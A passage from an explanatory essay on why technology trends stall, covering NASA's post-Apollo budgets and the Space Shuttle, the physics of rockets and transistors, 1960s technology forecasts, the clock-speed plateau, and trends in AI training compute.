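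Nixon published his space policy on 7 March 1970. He wrote that people would "eventually" go to Mars, and that spending on space would have to take its place "within a rigorous system of national priorities". Logsdon (2014), in *Lessons from the Past*, writes that most later presidents have largely accepted this approach. NASA lost the special status it had during Apollo and has had to compete with other agencies for money ever since. Nixon was also losing interest in the Moon. He slept through the launch of Apollo 15 in July 1971 and was already looking for a way to cancel the last two missions, but he let them fly.

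On 5 January 1972 Nixon approved the Space Shuttle, the one large piece of the 1969 plan to survive. George Low, NASA's second-in-command, had argued in 1970 that the Shuttle would let the country keep sending people into space without committing itself to a major new goal. That suited Nixon, who did not want such a goal. When the last crew left the Moon in December 1972, he said that nobody else might walk there for the rest of the century. This was one of the few accurate long-range forecasts of the period, and Nixon's own decisions did much to make it come true.

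### A trend in spending

NASA's spending had started to fall long before Nixon took office. The table shows it by fiscal year, using figures from the federal government's historical budget tables.

| Fiscal year | Billions of dollars | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.7 | 0.8% |
| 1962 | 1.3 | 1.2% |
| 1963 | 2.6 | 2.3% |
| 1964 | 4.2 | 3.5% |
| 1965 | 5.1 | 4.3% |
| 1966 | 5.9 | 4.4% |
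| 1967 | 5.4 | 3.4% |
| 1968 | 4.7 | 2.7% |
| 1969 | 4.3 | 2.3% |
| 1970 | 3.8 | 1.9% |
| 1972 | 3.4 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.3 | 1.0% |
| 1980 | 5.0 | 0.8% |

NASA's spending grew by about 50 percent a year between 1961 and 1966. If NASA's budget and the federal budget had both kept growing at the rates of those years, NASA's budget would have equaled the entire federal budget by about 1975. Growth that fast had to end, and it did in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing. Adjusted for inflation, spending then fell by almost two-thirds in eight years.

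Because spacecraft take years to build, crews kept going farther while the budget shrank. The missions of 1968 and 1969 used equipment that Congress had paid for in the middle of the decade. On 1 August 1968, before any crew had flown in an Apollo spacecraft, James Webb, then NASA's administrator, refused to order parts for a sixteenth and a seventeenth Saturn V. By the time of the Moon landing, the workforce on NASA's projects had fallen from 420,000 to about 190,000. A plot of missions made in July 1969 would have shown the steepest progress in the history of exploration, although the budget had been falling for three years.

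According to Logsdon, the largest percentage cuts to NASA's budget came under Lyndon Johnson, who was paying for the Vietnam War and new social programmes and left his successor, Richard Nixon, to decide what should follow Apollo. Nixon deliberately gave space a low priority.

Von Braun told the committee that the Mars plan would need about 0.6 percent of the country's gross national product in 1975. NASA spent about 0.2 percent that year. If the 1969 estimates left out future inflation, as such estimates usually did, Option I needed $8–10 billion in 1980, when NASA spent the equivalent of $2.2 billion, and Option II needed $5.7 billion in 1976, when NASA spent the equivalent of $2.4 billion. The budgets of the later 1970s were therefore in the $2–3 billion range for which the Space Task Group had planned no crewed flight. No Americans flew in space between July 1975 and April 1981, while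 NASA spent much of its money building the Shuttle.

The expedition would also have cost more than its supporters admitted. Boeing's 1968 study estimated that a Mars programme would cost $29 billion, thirteen times NASA's annual spending in the mid-1970s. The budget office's staff thought $40–100 billion was more likely.

### The Space Shuttle's flight rate

Mueller planned for the Shuttle to fly 90 times a year by 1980, with 42 flights to supply the space station and 48 to support the Moon base. Nixon's science advisers, who recommended the Shuttle in March 1970, quoted an estimate of $5 million a flight. When Nixon approved the Shuttle in 1972, neither the station nor the base had funding. NASA still assumed about 580 flights between 1979 and 1990, nearly fifty a year, at $10.5 million each.

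The Shuttle first flew in April 1981 and had made only 38 flights by the end of 1990. In its busiest year, 1985, it flew nine times. It made 135 flights before NASA retired it in 2011, an average of four or five a year, and the crews died on two of them. The programme cost roughly $190–200 billion in 2010 dollars, or more than $1.4 billion a flight. The promised $10.5 million a flight is about $56 million in the same dollars, but it covered only operating costs, not development. NASA's own figure for a single mission near the end of the programme was about $450 million, still eight times the forecast.

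The two forecasts depended on each other:

cost per flight = yearly fixed cost ÷ flights per year + extra cost of one more flight

The fixed cost covers launch pads, factories and thousands of specialists, who have to be paid whether or not anything flies. If it is $3 billion a year, each flight's share is $60 million at fifty flights a year and $600 million at five. The Shuttle could therefore be cheap only if it flew often, which required either low prices or government funding for many payloads. NASA tried to increase the number of flights by putting nearly all American satellites, including military ones, on the Shuttle.

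Engineering problems made matters worse. NASA had planned to prepare a Shuttle for its next flight in about two weeks, but the fastest turnaround took about seven, because technicians had to inspect thousands of heat-resistant tiles and overhaul the engines. As early as October 1971, Alexander Flax, who led a panel of presidential advisers on the Shuttle, had reported that most members doubted the programme could succeed without long-term political support like Apollo's, and that he saw no sign of it.

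President Reagan approved a space station in 1984, and its first part reached orbit in 1998, 21 years after the date proposed in Options II and III.

### Why chemical rockets are so heavy

A rocket pushes itself forward by throwing material backward, and it has to carry all of that material with it. The rocket equation gives the change in speed it can achieve:

Δv = v_e × ln(m₀ ÷ m₁)

Here Δv is the change in speed, v_e the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass before the engine fires and m₁ the mass afterwards. Solved for the masses, it becomes

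m₀ ÷ m₁ = e^(Δv ÷ v_e)

The required mass therefore grows exponentially with the change in speed. A Saturn V weighed more than 2,800 tonnes at lift-off, and the capsule that brought three people home from the Moon weighed about five tonnes.

Faster exhaust helps enormously, which is why von Braun wanted nuclear engines. In these a reactor heats hydrogen, whose light molecules leave the nozzle at about 8.1 kilometres per second, compared with about 4.35 for the best chemical rockets of the time. Each of his ships was to weigh 190 tons when it left Mars orbit and 80 tons when it was back in Earth orbit. If all the missing weight was propellant, the engines would have changed the ship's speed by

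8.1 × ln(190 ÷ 80) ≈ 7.0 kilometres per second

With chemical engines, the same 80 tons would need a starting weight of

80 × e^(7.0 ÷ 4.35) ≈ 400 tons

The ship would need still more propellant to carry the extra 210 tons to Mars and slow them down on arrival.

In 1971, NASA's Houston centre studied a Mars expedition with chemical engines. Portree reports that a single ship would have needed 71 launches, 65 of them just to carry propellant. At the promised $5 million each, the launches would have cost $355 million. At the Shuttle's actual cost per flight, they would have cost about $100 billion in 2010 dollars, and at nine flights a year they would have taken almost eight years. These comparisons are rough because the Houston study assumed a different shuttle design, but they show how the need for propellant adds to a mission's cost.

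### Physics, cost and politics

A Mars expedition was physically possible even with chemical rockets, though it would have had to be very large, and a better engine was well under way. In December 1967 engineers in Nevada ran an experimental nuclear rocket at full power for an hour, and they expected to have a flight-ready version soon after 1975. But the engine was of little use without a Mars mission, and it had no launcher once the Saturn V production line closed. When the government ended the programme in 1973, the next technology on the envelope curve was already being tested, but there was no demand for it.

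But money alone would probably not have made the 1981 departure possible. When von Braun proposed a 640-day flight in August 1969, the longest spaceflight had been Gemini 7, at 14 days. No life-support system could run that long without fresh supplies, and doctors didn't know what nearly two years of weightlessness would do to a crew. The longest single flight so far, by the Russian doctor Valeri Polyakov in 1994–95, lasted 437 days. A well-funded programme might have reached Mars in the 1990s, but a 1982 landing would have required everything to work the first time.

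The expedition also struggled to find support. Budget office staff wrote in 1968 that they could think of almost no reason to keep people in orbit for more than 30 days except to prepare for a trip to the planets. Uncrewed probes could do most of the science for far less money. One of them, Mariner 6, flew past Mars four days before von Braun's presentation and photographed a cratered desert, which made life there seem less likely. A Gallup poll at the time found that 53 percent of Americans opposed a Mars mission and 39 percent favoured one.

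Most Americans had also opposed paying for a Moon landing in 1961, so public opinion can't be the whole explanation. Kennedy went ahead because the Soviet Union was winning the space race. In 1969 Senator J. W. Fulbright said that the most important reason for going to the Moon had been to beat the Russians, and by then the Americans had beaten them. Clay Whitehead, a White House aide, recalled that no one, at NASA or elsewhere, had ever given Nixon's staff a compelling reason to continue.

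The limit was mainly political, since a willing president and Congress could have kept NASA's budget at its 1966 level. But Nixon alone doesn't explain the stall, because the Soviet Union, under a very different political system, stopped too. Its Moon rocket failed in all four test flights between 1969 and 1972, and its leaders gave up on it in 1974. The rivalry had created the demand for deep-space flight, and once one side had won, neither government would pay what such flights cost with chemical rockets.

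### Would a cheaper launcher have kept the trend alive?

One objection is that crewed spaceflight stalled because launches stayed expensive. In 1969, Seamans had asked for a vehicle that would cut the cost of reaching orbit by a factor of ten or more. On this view, later plans for the Moon and Mars were never carried out because the Shuttle failed to do this.

Launch prices have fallen by Seamans's factor of ten since the 2010s. The Shuttle cost more than $1.4 billion per flight and carried up to about 27 tonnes, which is over $50,000 per kilogram. SpaceX, a private company, charges around $70 million to launch its partly reusable Falcon 9. The rocket carries about 17 tonnes to low orbit when the first stage lands for reuse, so the price is roughly $4,000 per kilogram. SpaceX has also achieved the flight rate that NASA promised for the Shuttle, with more than 160 Falcon 9 launches in 2025.

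Only four of those launches carried people. Most carried the company's own internet satellites, which bring in revenue. Cheaper launches greatly increased uncrewed spaceflight, but even in the busiest recent years, only about ten people were usually in orbit. Nobody has flown beyond low orbit on a Falcon 9 except on short trips slightly higher.

The rocket is only part of the cost of sending people into space. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2019 that a seat on SpaceX's crew capsule cost the agency about $55 million, or $220 million for a crew of four. The rocket's list price was then about $62 million, so a free rocket would have saved less than a third of the total. On a Mars expedition, the lander, living quarters and life support would make up an even larger share of the cost.

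The test isn't conclusive, because the Falcon 9 is too small to launch a lunar crew and lander together, and fifteen years may be too short for buyers to appear. SpaceX is developing Starship, a much larger rocket meant to be fully reusable, and NASA is paying the company for a version that can land on the Moon. A very cheap heavy launcher in 1975 would at least have made the decision to continue less painful, but somebody would still have had to make it.

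### Back to the Moon in 2026

In April 2026, astronauts left low Earth orbit for the first time since Apollo. NASA launched the four Artemis II crew members on the Space Launch System, an expensive single-use rocket. NASA's inspector general had estimated in 2022 that each of the first Artemis launches would cost about $4.1 billion, including the capsule. Congress had funded the rocket for more than a decade from a NASA budget that is now about a third of one percent of federal spending.

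The crew flew around the Moon without landing and reached 252,756 miles from Earth. That was 1.6 percent farther than the previous record of 248,655 miles, which Apollo 13 had set 56 years earlier.

Under the schedule NASA revised in February 2026, Artemis III will stay in Earth orbit in 2027 to practise docking with the commercial landers, and Artemis IV will make the programme's first landing in 2028. China intends to land its own astronauts by 2030, so Congress faces a rival lunar programme for the first time since the 1960s.

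Apollo 10's speed record of 24,791 miles per hour still stands, and the Artemis II capsule returned slightly slower. Any crew returning from the Moon reaches the atmosphere at close to escape velocity, so beating the record by a wide margin would require a return from much farther away, such as Mars.

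## Why computing kept growing when the other trends stopped

Airliner speed, crewed spaceflight and American energy use per person all stalled within about twenty years, so several writers have looked for a single cause. J. Storrs Hall blames the energy plateau and the regulation that he thinks produced it. The economist Robert Gordon argues that industrial countries had used up a set of inventions that could happen only once. Computing is a good test of both explanations because it kept growing in the same country over the same years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Apple sold a laptop chip with 57 billion in 2021, so the number doubled about every two years.

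### Hall's argument from energy

Hall argues that the inventions people expected in the 1950s and 1960s, such as flying cars, needed plentiful energy, and that the more energy an invention needed, the further it fell short of expectations. On this view, technological progress slowed in the 1970s because energy use per person stopped growing.

The plateau in American energy use per person began in 1973, too late to have caused the stall in airliner speed or the fall in NASA's budget. In the 1960s, energy use per person was still growing quickly, but airliners were already stuck at the 707's speed and NASA's budget had begun to fall.

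Crewed spaceflight never used much of the country's energy. The fuel in a Saturn V held about 37 trillion joules, as much energy as the United States used every 16 seconds in 1970. Making and chilling the propellants took more energy, but even ten times the energy in the fuel would have been less than three minutes of national use.

Hall also claims that the energy plateau was self-inflicted, and his best evidence is nuclear power. In *The Anti-Promethean Backlash*, the policy writer Brink Lindsey, whom Hall persuaded, repeats the figures. In the 1950s and 1960s the cost of new nuclear plants fell by about 25 percent with every doubling of total capacity, until regulation stopped the decline in the 1970s. Engineers call this pattern a learning curve:

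cost after n doublings = starting cost × 0.75^n

Five doublings of capacity would cut the cost by three-quarters. Costs on a learning curve fall only as capacity doubles, which takes ten years when demand for electricity grows by 7 percent a year and 28 years when it grows by 2.5 percent. Safety rules made later reactors more expensive, but slower demand would have delayed the savings even if regulators had done nothing.

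French politics favoured nuclear power, and the country built most of its reactors in about fifteen years, starting in the 1970s. They supply around two-thirds of its electricity. Yet the French use only about half as much energy per person as Americans, and their airliners fly no faster than those of other countries.

Hall thinks a change in culture lay behind the regulation. He argues that once rich societies had met their material needs, people cared more about love, esteem and self-expression, and took technology for granted or turned against it. Lindsey describes a backlash in the 1960s and 1970s against going bigger, faster, farther and higher, and compares it with the Ming dynasty's decision to abandon its treasure fleets. This cultural change may help explain why Congress voted against the supersonic airliner in 1971 and why reactor rules became stricter, but it doesn't explain why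 airliner speed levelled off in 1958, or why the Soviet Union, which had no comparable environmental movement, gave up trying to land people on the Moon.

Hall replies that the plateau in energy use didn't affect computing because chips needed little energy. But early computers used a great deal. ENIAC, completed in 1945, drew about 150 kilowatts and performed 5,000 additions a second, or 30 joules per addition. At that rate, a phone that did ten billion additions a second would need 300 gigawatts, more than half of the average electricity output of the United States. Computing now needs little energy per operation because engineers reduced the requirement by a factor of many billions. Hall's reply doesn't explain why they could do this for arithmetic but not for flying.

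### Inventions that could happen only once

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon argues that some inventions matter far more than others, and that an unusual number of the important ones arrived in the late nineteenth century, including electric light and power, the internal combustion engine and running water in homes. These inventions took until about 1970 to reach nearly everyone. Many of the resulting gains, such as those from indoor plumbing, could happen only once. Later inventions, in his view, mostly improved entertainment, communication and information, which are a smaller part of life.

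He supports this with estimates of growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more workers and equipment cannot account for. This growth averaged 1.89 percent a year between 1920 and 1970 but only 0.57 percent between 1970 and 1994. Computers and the internet helped raise the rate to 1.03 percent in the following decade, after which it fell to 0.40 percent.

This account better explains the different dates, because each invention would reach its limit at its own time. It fits the saturation of air conditioning in California very well, but it is weaker on speed. Robert Gordon cites the change from the horse to the Boeing 707 as something that could happen only once, but someone in 1930 could have said the same about the change from the horse to the express train. A forecaster needs a separate reason to know that a step is the last. For airliners, that reason was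 the sharp rise in drag near the speed of sound. The account also doesn't explain the stall in crewed spaceflight, since very few people had ever had the chance to travel to space.

Robert Gordon was writing about living standards and productivity, so the growth of computing does not refute him. A chip can have a thousand times as many transistors without making office workers a thousand times as productive. But his argument does not explain why the number of transistors kept doubling.

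### Forecasts made in the same years

In the essay with his speed curve, Stine also extended a curve of the number of circuits in a computer. He thought a digital computer might have four billion circuits by 1970, as many as he believed the human brain had. The CDC 6600, the fastest computer of the mid-1960s, had about 400,000 transistors. If each cell of a computer's memory counts as a circuit, the Cray-2 supercomputer passed four billion in 1985, fifteen years late. The trend did last for decades, but Stine drew the curve too steeply.

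Gordon Moore, the research director of the chip maker Fairchild, made a much more accurate forecast in 1965. He had noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he extended the trend from about 60 components in 1965 to 65,000 in 1975. The most complex chips of 1975 came within about a factor of two of that. Moore then changed the doubling time to two years, and the forecast became known as Moore's law. He had plotted the number of components at which each component was cheapest to make, rather than the record number on a chip, so he was forecasting what manufacturers would want to sell.

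Professional forecasters used similar methods for every field. Time's 1960s essay *The Futurists* called extrapolation their basic tool. The best-known forecasts came from Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research group. Their 1967 book *The Year 2000* lists a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century.

*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright (2002) had the list scored for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* Eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 percent of the forecasts met this standard. The figure was about 80 percent in computers and communication, but no higher than about 50 percent in any of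 the other eight fields, which included transport, aerospace, health and materials.

The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and multiple uses for lasers. The four worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The futurist Andy Hines later graded the whole list himself and judged that 49 percent of the forecasts had clearly happened and another 25 percent had come close.

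Kahn and Wiener had been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. For a second list of less likely innovations, they would accept odds between five to one against and five to one on. Odds of five to one on mean a probability of 83 percent, so Muehlhauser infers that they thought each item on the main list even more likely. Long-range forecasts can be more accurate. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, judged the overall accuracy of a group of 1990s forecasts for 2020 to be quite high.

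The gap between 80 and 50 percent may make computing look more predictable than it was. "Pervasive business use of computers" was easy to predict by 1967, and Muehlhauser points out that nobody had asked other experts at the time how likely the hundred items were. Some computing forecasts were more daring. The economist John Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, credits the Hudson Institute with predicting fax machines, instant credit and banking systems, pagers, and "perhaps even two-way pocket phones".

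The list is also evidence against Hall's reply about energy. Health and biotechnology need little energy, yet Albright's panel accepted no more than about half of the forecasts in either field as correct. Hall could blame drug regulation for some of the failures, but the hibernation forecast failed because nobody knew how to make hibernation work. Other forecasts failed for lack of demand. Kay observed in 1998 that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but people did not want them.

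Albright's explanation is that computing had been steadily gaining capability and falling in cost, and that both trends were already visible in 1967. Greater capability allowed more complex uses, and lower costs let more people experiment and contribute. This is plausible, but aviation had looked similar a few years earlier, when jets were faster and cheaper per seat than propeller airliners. A forecaster also needed to know whether the next improvement would again raise capability and lower cost.

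### RAND's panels of experts

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (T. J. Gordon and Helmer, 1964) gives the results of a study in which the RAND Corporation used the Delphi method in 1963 and 1964 to ask experts about the next fifty years. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Half of those 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels each received four questionnaires about two months apart. For most technologies, panel members gave the year by which a development had an even chance of happening, and the median answer became the panel's forecast.

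| Development | Panel's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1969 |
| Crewed Moon landing | 1968–1970 | 1969 |
| Permanent Moon base | by 1984 | none by 2026 |
| Crewed flights past Mars and Venus | by 1984 | none by 2026 |
| Automatic translating machines | by 1984 | in wide use from the 2000s |
| Crewed Mars landing | by 2000 | none by 2026 |
| Machine scoring above 150 on an IQ test | by 2000 | none by 2000 |

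The space panel forecast projects that governments had already funded very accurately, but it was much too optimistic about everything after them. Its members agreed closely on events expected within fifteen years. Gordon and Helmer attributed this agreement to the firm timetable that the specialists expected to keep, but a change in the budget could still make the forecasts wrong.

The automation forecasts were not much better, although the underlying hardware trend continued. The panel expected automation of office work and services to displace 25 percent of the workforce before 1980, but American employment grew by about 40 percent between 1964 and 1979. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), RAND's own retrospective, counts automated translation among the successes, which is generous given that the panel expected a translation machine by 1984. Faster hardware was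 not enough, because programmers still had to work out how to translate.

RAND's population panel deliberately forecast slower growth than a simple extrapolation would have given. It expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, but there were about 6.1 billion. RAND's experts made the opposite mistake with spaceflight, expecting progress to continue just before it stopped.

### Why smaller transistors were better and cheaper

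A transistor in a computer is a switch that one electrical signal uses to control another. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and reduce its voltage in the same proportion. The power it uses is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores for each volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches each second. If each length shrinks to 71 percent, the transistor takes up half the area. Its capacitance and voltage also fall to 71 percent, and it can switch 1.41 times as often because the charge has less far to travel. Its power is then

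0.71 × 0.71² × 1.41 ≈ 0.5

Under Dennard scaling, each time transistors shrink, twice as many fit on the chip and each uses half as much power, so the chip gets no hotter. The table shows the effect of repeated shrinking.

| | One generation | Ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors in the same area | × 2 | × 1,024 |
| Switching speed | × 1.41 | × 32 |
| Energy for each switch | × 0.35 | ÷ 33,000 |
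| Power for the same area | unchanged | unchanged |

Manufacturers followed this recipe only loosely. For example, they kept many chips at 5 volts through the 1980s. But shrinking transistors still made them faster, more energy-efficient and cheaper at once. If a new process raises the cost of making a silicon wafer by 20 percent and doubles the number of transistors on it, the cost per transistor falls by 40 percent.

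A bit of information has no fixed size, so engineers can store it in a smaller charge as long as the circuit can still distinguish a one from a zero. They could not similarly shrink an airline passenger, a living room that needs heating or an astronaut who needs air. Supersonic speed also made every airline seat more expensive.

Computing also started much further from its physical limits. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat:

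minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This is Landauer's minimum, and at room temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Intel's 1971 microprocessor used roughly half a watt to run 2,300 transistors at 740,000 cycles a second, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per transistor per cycle, which is a hundred billion times the minimum. The comparison is rough, and a reliable chip needs a wide margin above the minimum, but the gap left room to halve the energy per transistor per cycle more than thirty times. By contrast, the Boeing 707 already cruised only about 15 percent below the speed of sound.

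A well-informed forecaster could have known this at the time. Landauer published his result six years before Kahn and Wiener's book came out, and engineers had understood wave drag since the 1940s. But being far from a physical limit doesn't guarantee progress, because someone still has to find a way to get closer to it and buyers have to pay for the work.

Falling prices brought in new buyers. By commonly quoted industry figures, the average American integrated circuit cost $50 in 1962 and $2.33 in 1968. The armed forces and the space programme bought nearly all of them at first, and the Apollo guidance computer alone accounted for a large share of early demand. By 1968 the military share had fallen to about 37 percent. Cheaper chips went into business computers, then pocket calculators, personal computers and phones. When halving the price more than doubles the number of chips sold, the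 industry's revenue rises, and it can pay for the next generation of factories. The cost of a factory has risen from a few million dollars around 1970 to more than $10 billion.

Crewed spaceflight, like computing, started with the US government as its customer, but it attracted too few other customers. If Congress had lost interest in computers in 1970, banks and insurance companies would still have bought them.

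Moore's law also became a plan. *The Art of Forecasting and Futures Planning* (2011), published in the US National Security Agency's magazine *The Next Wave*, describes how an observation about past growth came to set benchmarks for future growth. Chip makers and their suppliers could time their research to be ready for the same generation of chips. A shared target probably helped, but aircraft makers had targets too, and Boeing's plan for a Mach 2.7 airliner did not make such an aircraft affordable. The article also notes that predictions of the end of Moore's law had so far always been wrong.

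### The clock-speed plateau

One of computing's most familiar trends, the rise in clock speed, did stop. Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes each second, and advertisers promoted it for decades much as airlines had promoted miles per hour. The clock speed of Intel's processors rose by almost 30 percent a year, from 740 kilohertz in 1971 to 3.8 gigahertz at the end of 2004. At that rate it would have reached about 670 gigahertz by 2024, but Intel's fastest desktop processor that year ran at 6.2 gigahertz, and only in short bursts.

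The cause was voltage. A transistor switches on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold, but a little current leaks through even when it is off. To keep lowering the operating voltage, engineers also had to lower the threshold, and this increased the leakage:

leakage current ∝ 10^(−V_t ÷ S)

V_t is the threshold voltage. S depends mainly on temperature and cannot fall below about 60 millivolts at room temperature in a conventional transistor. So even in the best case, lowering the threshold from 400 to 280 millivolts multiplies the leakage by a hundred. In a chip with more than a hundred million transistors, this leakage wastes a lot of power. Shrinking the transistor does not help, because the leakage comes from the random thermal energy of electrons.

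By the early 2000s voltages had fallen to a little over one volt and could not fall much further. If the voltage stays the same while everything else shrinks as before, the power of each transistor becomes

0.71 × 1² × 1.41 ≈ 1

Each transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor, and twice as many fit in the same area, so the heat from each square centimetre doubles with each generation. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 already produced about 100 watts per square centimetre, more than ten times as much as a kitchen hotplate. Two more generations would have brought that to about 400 watts. In October 2004 Intel dropped its plan for a 4-gigahertz version.

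This was an economic limit with a physical cause, like the one that stopped airliner speed. Enthusiasts have run processors at more than 9 gigahertz by cooling them with liquid helium, but few people would pay for that in a desktop computer. A gap had opened between record and typical speeds, as it did in aviation.

### More processors instead of faster ones

Transistors continued to shrink, so manufacturers used the additional ones to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. A slower core can run at a somewhat lower voltage. If voltage falls in proportion to clock speed, power varies with the cube of the speed, and two cores at 80 percent speed use

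2 × 0.8³ ≈ 1.02

times the power of one core at full speed. Together they can do 1.6 times as much work. Intel began selling dual-core desktop processors in 2005, and by 2024 AMD had a server chip with 192 cores.

The fastest supercomputers had already taken this route. In November 2004 IBM's Blue Gene/L became the fastest computer in the world, performing about 71 trillion calculations a second with 32,768 processors. Each ran at only 700 megahertz, slower than the processor in an ordinary PC. Twenty years later El Capitan, an American supercomputer, reached 1.7 quintillion calculations a second, about 25,000 times as many. Part of that increase came from building a larger machine, which uses around 30 megawatts, so the increase overstates the improvement in chips. But calculations per second grew by about 66 percent a year, while desktop clock speeds grew by less than 3 percent.

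Parallel processors could not replace faster ones for every purpose. If a share p of a program can run in parallel on n processors, Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speed-up:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

If 95 percent of a program's work can run in parallel, a hundred processors make it about 17 times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than 20 times as fast. People waiting for step-by-step calculations therefore noticed the plateau, but people rendering images did not, because thousands of small processors can work on different parts of an image at once. Graphics chips built to do this later became the basis of AI chips.

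A forecaster in 2004 who extrapolated clock speeds would have been wrong by a factor of a hundred, while one who extrapolated transistor counts would have been roughly right. Computer customers could get more of what they wanted without faster clocks, just as airline customers had when airlines carried more passengers in larger aircraft that flew at the speed of the 707.

The plateau in clock speeds is further evidence against Hall's and Lindsey's explanations. No regulator had limited clock speeds, and neither an energy shortage nor a cultural turn against technology had affected the chip industry. A trend can stop for technical and economic reasons in an otherwise booming industry.

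### How far four cases can take the argument

The comparison suggests that computing kept growing because each improvement also cut the cost per operation, the technology started far from its physical limits, and lower prices brought in new buyers. Airliner speed and crewed spaceflight lacked this combination. American energy use fits less neatly, because energy had been cheaper for decades before 1970 and demand levelled off only later.

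Four cases are very few, and they are not a random sample. Three were chosen because they stalled, and computing because it didn't. If a feature has nothing to do with stalls and each case has an even chance of having it, it will still separate computing from the other three one time in eight. Anyone who considers eight such features should therefore expect one to fit by chance. Light regulation also separates computing from the rest, and these cases alone cannot rule out that it mattered.

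The explanations of the individual trends are much more secure because they do not depend on the comparison. Engineers can measure wave drag in a wind tunnel and leakage in a laboratory. It remains uncertain whether the same conditions would correctly separate other technologies that stalled from those that kept growing.

Solar panels are an encouraging example. Their price per watt fell by more than 99 percent between the mid-1970s and 2019, and as it fell, their use spread from satellites to remote telephones and then to ordinary roofs. But a rapid fall in costs may not last. On Hall's own figures, the cost of nuclear power was falling quickly in the 1960s, and a forecaster who relied on that trend would have wrongly expected very cheap reactors by 1980.

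## Physical limits on AI's computing power, electricity and data

In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3.1, a large language model, on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. The job took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs). That total is the model's training compute, and it is the product of four factors:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × length of the run

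Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the run actually uses. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 72 days is 6.2 million seconds, so the run must have had a utilisation of about 40 percent:

16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 6.2 million ≈ 4 × 10²⁵

The figures for this run come from *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI's inputs. Epoch AI has also estimated how fast each factor has grown in the largest models since 2018.

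| Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | × 1.69 |
| Speed per chip | × 1.41 |
| Length of the run | × 1.53 |
| Utilisation (only 22 models) | × 1.1 |
| Training compute, measured directly | × 4.2 |

The four factors multiply to 4.0, slightly less than the direct estimate, because the group's data for each factor covers different models. Growth has been faster since 2020. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts it at a factor of 5 a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

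Two of the factors will soon have little more to give. Utilisation can't exceed 100 percent, so from 40 percent it can contribute at most another factor of 2.5. Longer runs stop paying because of what a developer gives up by starting early. Someone who wants to release a model on a certain date can start now, or wait and use better chips and methods for a shorter time. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the useful computing in a run of length T is proportional to

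T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year and that better methods are worth a further factor of 3. This makes g = ln(1.35 × 3) ≈ 1.4, and the best length about 8.6 months. The longest runs have been growing by 1.4 times a year since 2020 and would reach that length around May 2027, though the estimate runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

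On the same formula, a year-long run yields only 6 percent less than the optimal nine-month run. But once runs stop getting longer, growth slows from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

### Has training compute already slowed?

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Every previous GPT model had used far more than the one before. On the old pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

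Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change of method. Developers first pre-train a model to predict text, then post-train it on chosen tasks. Post-training used to take about a hundredth as much computing as pre-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make it far more productive by training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. As a rough illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and could apply the new techniques faster to a smaller model.

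The saving in compute was temporary. Post-training compute was growing by perhaps ten times every four months, and at that rate it would catch up with pre-training compute in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would nearly triple total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to resume its earlier growth with GPT-6.

Outsiders can't easily check whether it did, because the leading companies no longer disclose the figures and Epoch AI has little data on their models after early 2025. The largest training run Epoch AI has listed is xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 25 times its estimate for GPT-4, released 28 months earlier, or growth of about 4 times a year. For the leading models of 2026 there are only informal guesses. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post by Vladimir Nesov, puts the largest at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.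 If that is right, growth since GPT-4 has averaged about 3.6 times a year, which is slower than the trend but far from a plateau.

A shortage of hardware doesn't explain why OpenAI chose to put less of its computing power into a single model with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. At 40 percent utilisation, the 2024 chips could have performed 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a hundred days. OpenAI couldn't have used all of them for one run, since it was using many to answer users' questions and others to run experiments, but its supply was growing fast.

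### Electricity

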